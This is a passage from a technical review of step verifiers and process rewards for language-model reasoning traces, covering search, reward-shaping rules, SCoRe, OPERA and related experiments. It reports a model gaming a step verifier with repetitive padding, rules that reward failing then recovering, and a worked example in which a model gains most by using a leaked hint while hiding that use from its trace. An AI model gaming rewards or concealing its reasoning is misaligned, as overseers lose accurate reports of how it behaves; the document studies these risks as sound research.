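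Value-guided search also raised the accuracy of larger solvers, from 50.5% to 56.4% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 59.6% to 61.0% for a 14-billion-parameter model. On AIME25, however, the 14-billion model scored 67.0% with a simple majority vote and 59.6% with value-guided search. The value model may be less useful for larger solvers because it was trained on the smallest model's completions and so underestimates how often a stronger model recovers from errors. Another possible explanation is the difference in search budget, which was 128 traces for the 7-billion model and 64 for the 14-billion model.

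Other results also favour verifiers trained for the task. The verifier that Yang and colleagues trained with labels for repairs did well in best-of-64 selection, and ReasonFlux-PRM beat a majority vote in its developers' own tests. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) reports that pruning can also work when unfinished traces are judged by the solver's internal activations. With an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, this method was faster and more accurate than the methods it was compared with, on average across AIME, HMMT and GPQA-Diamond.

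Pruning may also be worthwhile even if it only saves computation. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* scores candidates before they finish a step and drops the weak ones. On mathematics benchmarks, this reduced computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 without lowering accuracy. But savings measured on ordinary solutions may not carry over to long traces, where the model can still correct a weak start.

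### A baseline test before use

Before using step scores on reasoning traces, it makes sense to compare them with three simpler methods on questions with known answers:

- a majority vote, with no verifier
- a whole-answer verifier
- the same step verifier, applied only to the final solutions

The third comparison shows whether reading the trace adds anything, because the verifier stays the same and only the text changes. It is best to test on questions that were not used to train the verifier or choose its settings. If the answers are proofs or essays, there may be nothing to count in a majority vote, but the other two comparisons still apply.

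All the methods should have the same computing budget, including the cost of verification and of any traces that the search deletes. Reading a token takes a model roughly as many arithmetic operations as writing one, and the number grows with the size of the model. A 72-billion-parameter verifier that reads traces by a 32-billion-parameter model therefore uses about 2.25 times as many operations as it took to write them. For the cost of writing and scoring eight traces, one could write 26 and take a majority vote. Feng, Chen and colleagues gave both methods the same number of traces, which favoured the step verifier, and it still didn't win. (Writing is slower than reading in practice, so anyone who cares mainly about time or money should measure those instead.)

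The share of questions with at least one correct candidate answer is also worth recording. If it is barely higher than the majority vote's accuracy, no verifier can improve much on the vote by selecting among the candidates, and the test needs harder questions.

One way to compare two methods is to count the questions that only one of them gets right. If there are 20 such questions and the step verifier gets 13 of them right, the result is only weak evidence that it is better, because a split at least that uneven happens by chance about a quarter of the time. If it gets 15 right, the chance is about 4%.

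Guided search needs one more comparison, with the same verifier choosing among finished traces. The results lead to different choices:

| Result at equal compute | What to use |
|---|---|
| A majority vote does as well as any verifier | The majority vote |
| A whole-answer verifier does as well as step scores | The whole-answer verifier |
| The step verifier does as well on final solutions as on traces | The step verifier, on final solutions only |
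| Step scores on traces beat all three baselines, but search adds nothing | Step scores, to choose among finished traces |
| Search also beats selection with the same verifier | Guided search, in blocks long enough to contain a repair |

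## Rewarding the trace in training

A bad score affects at most one answer when a verifier is used only to choose among finished answers, but using the score as a training reward makes high-scoring text more common, including text that the verifier scores too highly. The rule that turns verdicts into rewards also matters, because a badly chosen rule can reinforce bad habits even if every verdict is right.

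### Two rules that backfire

One simple rule subtracts a penalty for every wrong step. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and each wrong step subtracts 0.2. On a hard problem, a model that tries several approaches might write four wrong steps on average and find the answer 60% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. A model that guesses in a single line might be right 10% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.08. Training would favour guessing, although exploring finds six times as many right answers. With these numbers, exploring earns more only if the penalty is below about 0.16 per step.

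The opposite rule rewards repairs. Suppose a right answer scores 1, each repair adds 1, and errors carry no penalty. In the counting problem, trace A double-counts the multiples of 10, corrects the total and answers 40, so it scores 2. A trace that immediately subtracts the overlap scores 1, and one that makes and repairs two errors before answering 40 scores 3. Because traces with a mistake and a repair score higher, training makes them more common, even if the model doesn't plan them. If the verifier counts trace B's empty check as a repair, trace B scores 1 despite its wrong answer.

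### Rewarding the change in the chance of success

The standard remedy is to reward each step for how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. If Vₜ is the estimated chance after step t, the bonus for that step is Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁. Suppose the chance is 0.7 at the start of trace A. The false total lowers it to 0.1, the repair brings it back to 0.7, and the remaining steps raise it to 1. The fall of 0.6 and the recovery of 0.6 cancel. Over a whole trace of T steps, everything cancels except the two ends:

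(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V_T − V_T₋₁) = V_T − V₀

The table compares the total reward under each rule, including 1 for a right answer. For the penalty, every step that builds on the false total counts as wrong.

| Rule | Right at once | Trace A, repaired | Trace B, unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 off per wrong step | 1 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| 1 extra per repair | 1 | 2 | 0 |
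| Change in chance of success | 1.3 | 1.3 | −0.7 |

This is a case of *potential-based reward shaping*, which goes back to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, give the general rule for moving from state s to state s′:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

R is the original reward, Φ is the potential (here, the estimated chance of success), and γ is the discount on later rewards (1 in the example). Any way of acting that is best under R′ is also best under R.

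The bonus therefore doesn't change which traces get the highest reward. It shows which steps helped or hurt, so training can discourage step 3 of trace A and encourage step 5. This requires giving the bonus to individual steps. If the whole trace gets a single reward, the bonus adds almost nothing, because V₀ is the same for every trace on the same question.

For the cancellation to hold, the estimate must depend only on the question and the text so far, and the same estimator must judge the text before and after a step. Drops in the estimate must count in full, or errors go unpenalized and the model can again gain reward by making and repairing them. The last value should come from checking the answer. If it comes from a verifier that gives a convincing wrong answer 0.9, the model can gain reward for wrong answers that look right.

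The sum comes out right even if the estimates in the middle are inaccurate. But if the estimator misses the false total, the estimated chance of a right answer doesn't fall at step 3 or rise at step 5, so the credit goes to the wrong steps. Even accurate estimates don't measure soundness. If the trace goes from the false total to "100 − 70 = 40", the chance of a right answer rises, so the second error earns a bonus.

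### SCoRe pays for improving on the first attempt

SCoRe, an early attempt to reward correction, works with two complete answers instead of one long trace. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) described it in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They had a model solve a problem, told it that there might be an error, and asked it to rewrite the solution, without revealing whether the first answer was right.

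Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't teach the model to correct itself. It learned to give its best answer at once and then leave it alone, which earns just as much on the training problems. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained in two stages. The first improved the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's answers, so that there were still mistakes to correct. The second trained both attempts and added a bonus to the second:

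bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is ideally above 1. The table gives the total for α = 2. Its last column shows what would happen if the first attempt also received α × r₁, as the potential-based rule would require with a starting potential of 0.

| First attempt | Second attempt | SCoRe total | With a bonus on both attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
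| Right | Right | 2 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 3 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

SCoRe's total reward can be gamed, because it is highest when the model fails first and then recovers. Whether training teaches the model to do this depends on how it assigns credit. If training updates the first attempt only on that attempt's own reward, the model gains nothing by failing it.

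The results show little sign of deliberate failure. On 500 MATH problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash's first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%. On HumanEval's programming problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro's first-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of about two problems.

Asking Gemini 1.5 Flash to check its work lowered its accuracy on MATH by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points after. Most of this 15.6-point improvement came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which it did on 15.8% of problems before training and 1.4% after. The share of problems on which it fixed a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. A model trained without the bonus gained 2.6 points on its second attempt instead of 4.4, a difference of nine problems.

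### Meta reinforcement fine-tuning rewards progress within a trace

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, applied the idea to long traces. They divide a trace into *episodes*, stretches of reasoning that end where a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" interrupts the flow. To find out how much an episode helped, they stop the model before and after it, tell it that time is up, and have it answer immediately. The episode's bonus is

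progress = accuracy after the episode − accuracy before it

They add this to the reward for a right final answer. They ultimately aim to minimise *regret*, the gap between the model's chance of success and the best achievable chance, added up over all episodes. Nobody knows the best achievable chance, so they use progress as a substitute.

A study of a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output suggested that such a reward was needed. On hard problems where the model wrote more than 40 episodes, later episodes often failed to raise accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Stopping earlier and taking a majority vote over several immediate answers worked better.

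The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems for two models with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None of the below | 54.5 | 44.9 |
| Right answers only | 55.0 | 46.0 |
| Right answers, with a penalty for length | 50.8 | – |
| Right answers and progress | 55.9 | 47.1 |

Qu and colleagues accurately describe the improvement as two to three times that of answer rewards alone, but the difference is only about one point for each model. The models also needed about a third fewer tokens than with answer rewards alone to reach the same performance, which is a more substantial gain. A direct penalty for length lowered DeepScaleR's average by 3.7 points, as one would expect if such a penalty also discourages useful exploration.

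This reward is hard to game. It relies on known answers, so there is no verifier to mislead, and an episode that introduces an error loses the reward that a later repair gains. However, because the model must answer immediately, the reward undervalues preparation, as does the causal-importance measure of Yu and colleagues. For example, an episode that contains only the decision to recount by a better method receives little reward. The method can also reward a lucky answer, because it checks only whether the answer is right.

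### Conditional reward modelling never pays for a repair

The method of Zhang and colleagues trains a verifier whose scores can replace answer checks during reinforcement learning. For each step, the verifier estimates h(t), the probability that the reasoning enters a "wrong state" at step t, given that it hasn't done so already. By definition, a trace in a wrong state can no longer reach the right answer. The chance of having stayed on course is

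S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

and the reward for step t is

rₜ = log(1 − h(t)) = log S(t) − log S(t − 1)

This is the potential-based formula with log S as the potential. But S(t) is a product of numbers no greater than 1, so it can never rise. If the verifier assigns the false total in trace A an h of 0.75, step 3 gets a reward of log 0.25, or about −1.39. The repair's reward is at most 0, so the trace never recovers the loss.

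Trace A does reach 40, so under the definition it was never in a wrong state, and a perfect estimate of h(3) would be low. But the verifier can't tell traces A and B apart at step 3, so if traces like B are common in its training data, it will penalise both.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reward | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | AIME24 | AIME25 |
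|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step verifier | 71.6 | 32.5 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| Conditional verifier | 77.8 | 39.3 | 43.3 | 23.3 |
| Answer check | 76.2 | 38.0 | 30.0 | 16.6 |
| Conditional verifier and answer check | 80.4 | 42.1 | 33.3 | 26.6 |

The conditional verifier did slightly better than the answer check, although it used no known answers during reinforcement learning. The AIME24 results are erratic. Adding the answer check lowered the number of solved problems from 13 to 10, probably by chance.

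In the same experiments, the model gamed the ordinary step verifier. Its reward rose quickly while its accuracy fell, and it filled its output with long repetitions. This didn't happen with the conditional verifier. Zhang and colleagues credit that verifier's close link to the final answer, but the sign of the reward may also help, because no step can receive more than 0 and the model therefore gains nothing by padding its output.

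The model also used more reflective phrases, such as "let's check", as training went on, even though repairs earned no reward. Counting these phrases doesn't show whether the model corrected more errors. The verifier was trained on ordinary solutions from Math-Shepherd, and its effect on long traces with real repairs is unknown.

### OPERA counts reflections that help

In creative writing there is no right answer to check. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, instead use a reference response and measure how probable the model finds it after each step of the trace. A reflection counts as productive if it contains a phrase such as "wait" or "let me think" and makes the reference more probable. The reflection reward is

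R_self = tanh(number of productive reflections / τ)

The tanh function levels off at 1, and τ determines how soon. With τ = 3, one productive reflection earns 0.32, three earn 0.76 and six earn 0.96.

This rule has the same flaw as rewarding repairs. A step that makes the reference less probable isn't penalized, so a trace could alternate between spoiling a plan and restoring it. Three such rounds would earn 0.76 without any net progress, while a good plan with no reflections would earn 0. The levelling off limits this gain but doesn't remove it. Jiang and colleagues count rises regardless of size, so that random fluctuations can't earn large rewards. But a tiny rise then counts as much as a large one, and a useless reflection that moves the probability up or down at random counts half the time.

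A second reward provides some protection. It ranks each trace and response against others for the same prompt by how probable they make the reference. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on four writing tests graded by language models.

| Training | HelloBench, completion | HelloBench, guided writing | Creative Writing V3 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 38.70 | 41.96 | 71.92 | 76.63 |
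| Reflection reward only | 33.69 | 46.60 | 68.56 | 77.01 |
| Ranking reward only | 38.92 | 41.63 | 71.29 | 77.15 |
| Both | 38.91 | 49.79 | 72.89 | 78.19 |

With only the reflection reward, the model got worse on two of the four tests. Jiang and colleagues suggest that rewarding only the process may encourage superficial overthinking. For mathematics, they left out the reflection reward and used a plain right-or-wrong reward.

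### The case for rewarding only the answer

The developers of DeepSeek-R1 decided against using step verifiers. According to Feng and colleagues, who compared step verifiers with a majority vote on two reasoning models, the DeepSeek-R1 report found no significant gain on complex reasoning and cites the difficulty of defining a step, the cost of labelling and the risk that models exploit the verifier. The repetitive output in experiments by Zhang and colleagues shows that such exploitation does happen. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), states more generally that a reward becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence.

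Feng and colleagues add that a model can learn to judge steps without step labels. On ProcessBench, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B averaged F1 scores of 83.5 and 83.7, against 78.3 for the step verifier Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. An ordinary Qwen model the same size as QwQ-32B scored 49.3. The reasoning models write out an analysis before their verdict, which may explain part of their lead. But when Feng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model by rewarding it only for right answers, its F1 on ProcessBench rose along with its answer accuracy, and often sooner.

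Later work weakens the case in two ways. Several step or trace rewards, including ReasonFlux-PRM and the methods above, have improved accuracy, though often by only a few points and mostly on small models. Also, a model that can recognise sound steps doesn't necessarily write them.

Kim and colleagues tested this in chess and on grade-school mathematics. They first fine-tuned models to write traces in a fixed format that lets a program find each claim. In chess, the model analyses candidate moves and gives a win rate for each. They then used reinforcement learning to reward either the answer alone or the answer plus every claim that a chess engine or simple arithmetic confirmed. The reward for claims gave more weight to the kinds the model still got wrong most often.

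In the table, a chess trace is consistent if the chosen move has the highest win rate in the trace. A mathematics trace is consistent if its conclusion matches the final answer.

| Task and model | Training | Right answers | Consistent traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning only | 21.2% | 96.1% |
| | Then answer reward | 53.4% | 72.1% |
| | Then answer and process reward | 53.6% | 97.8% |
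| Chess, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Fine-tuning only | 21.5% | 97.8% |
| | Then answer reward | 54.1% | 31.2% |
| | Then answer and process reward | 54.5% | 98.5% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B | Fine-tuning only | 44.6% | 82.1% |
| | Then answer reward | 76.0% | 62.1% |
| | Then answer and process reward | 76.3% | 88.9% |

The process reward barely changed accuracy, so these results support using it to improve traces rather than answers. With the answer reward alone, more than two thirds of the Llama-based model's moves contradicted its own analysis, and the process reward prevented this. On GSM8K, though, the process reward directly rewarded consistency, so some improvement there was expected.

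These traces follow a template that leaves little room for the false starts and corrections found in free-form traces. The checks also need a chess engine or a calculator, and no comparable tool exists for most claims in a long trace.

### Should a reward depend on the trace at all?

Rewarding the trace can undermine oversight, because people also read traces to find out how a model behaves. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a note in the prompt gives away the answer, and training subtracts 0.5 whenever the trace mentions using the note. A model that uses the note and mentions it gets 0.5. A model that solves the problem without the note and succeeds 60% of the time gets 0.6 on average, and one that uses the note without mentioning it gets 1. The penalty was meant to discourage using the note, but a model gets the most reward by using it and leaving that out of the trace, which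 makes the trace look cleaner but less informative.

One precaution, listed in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), is to keep automated graders from seeing the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. A grader can still read the final solution, as the one for DeepSeekMath-V2 does, and a separate verifier can read the trace to select answers or look for misconduct, provided its verdicts don't feed back into training. Fine-tuning on traces that a verifier has selected is a borderline case because, like rewarding the trace, it makes the preferred kind of trace more common.

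Supporters of process supervision can reply that leaving the trace out of the reward doesn't keep it informative. The chess traces became less consistent when only the move earned a reward, and in Yu and colleagues' puzzle experiments, answer rewards often produced reasoning that mattered less to the answer. A trace full of false or irrelevant claims is also a poor basis for oversight.

The two sides are partly concerned with different content. Penalising a model for admitting a shortcut strongly encourages it to hide shortcuts, while rewarding correct arithmetic does so only a little. A cautious compromise would be to reward only claims that a program can check against independent evidence, and never to reward or penalise what the trace reveals about hints, doubts or intentions. This would still influence what the model writes, and it might learn to write correct claims unrelated to how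 it reached its answer.

Accuracy and consistency scores can't establish whether that happens. A more direct test would be to train the same model with and without the process reward, plant hints in some test problems, and compare how often readers of both versions' traces can tell that the model used a hint.
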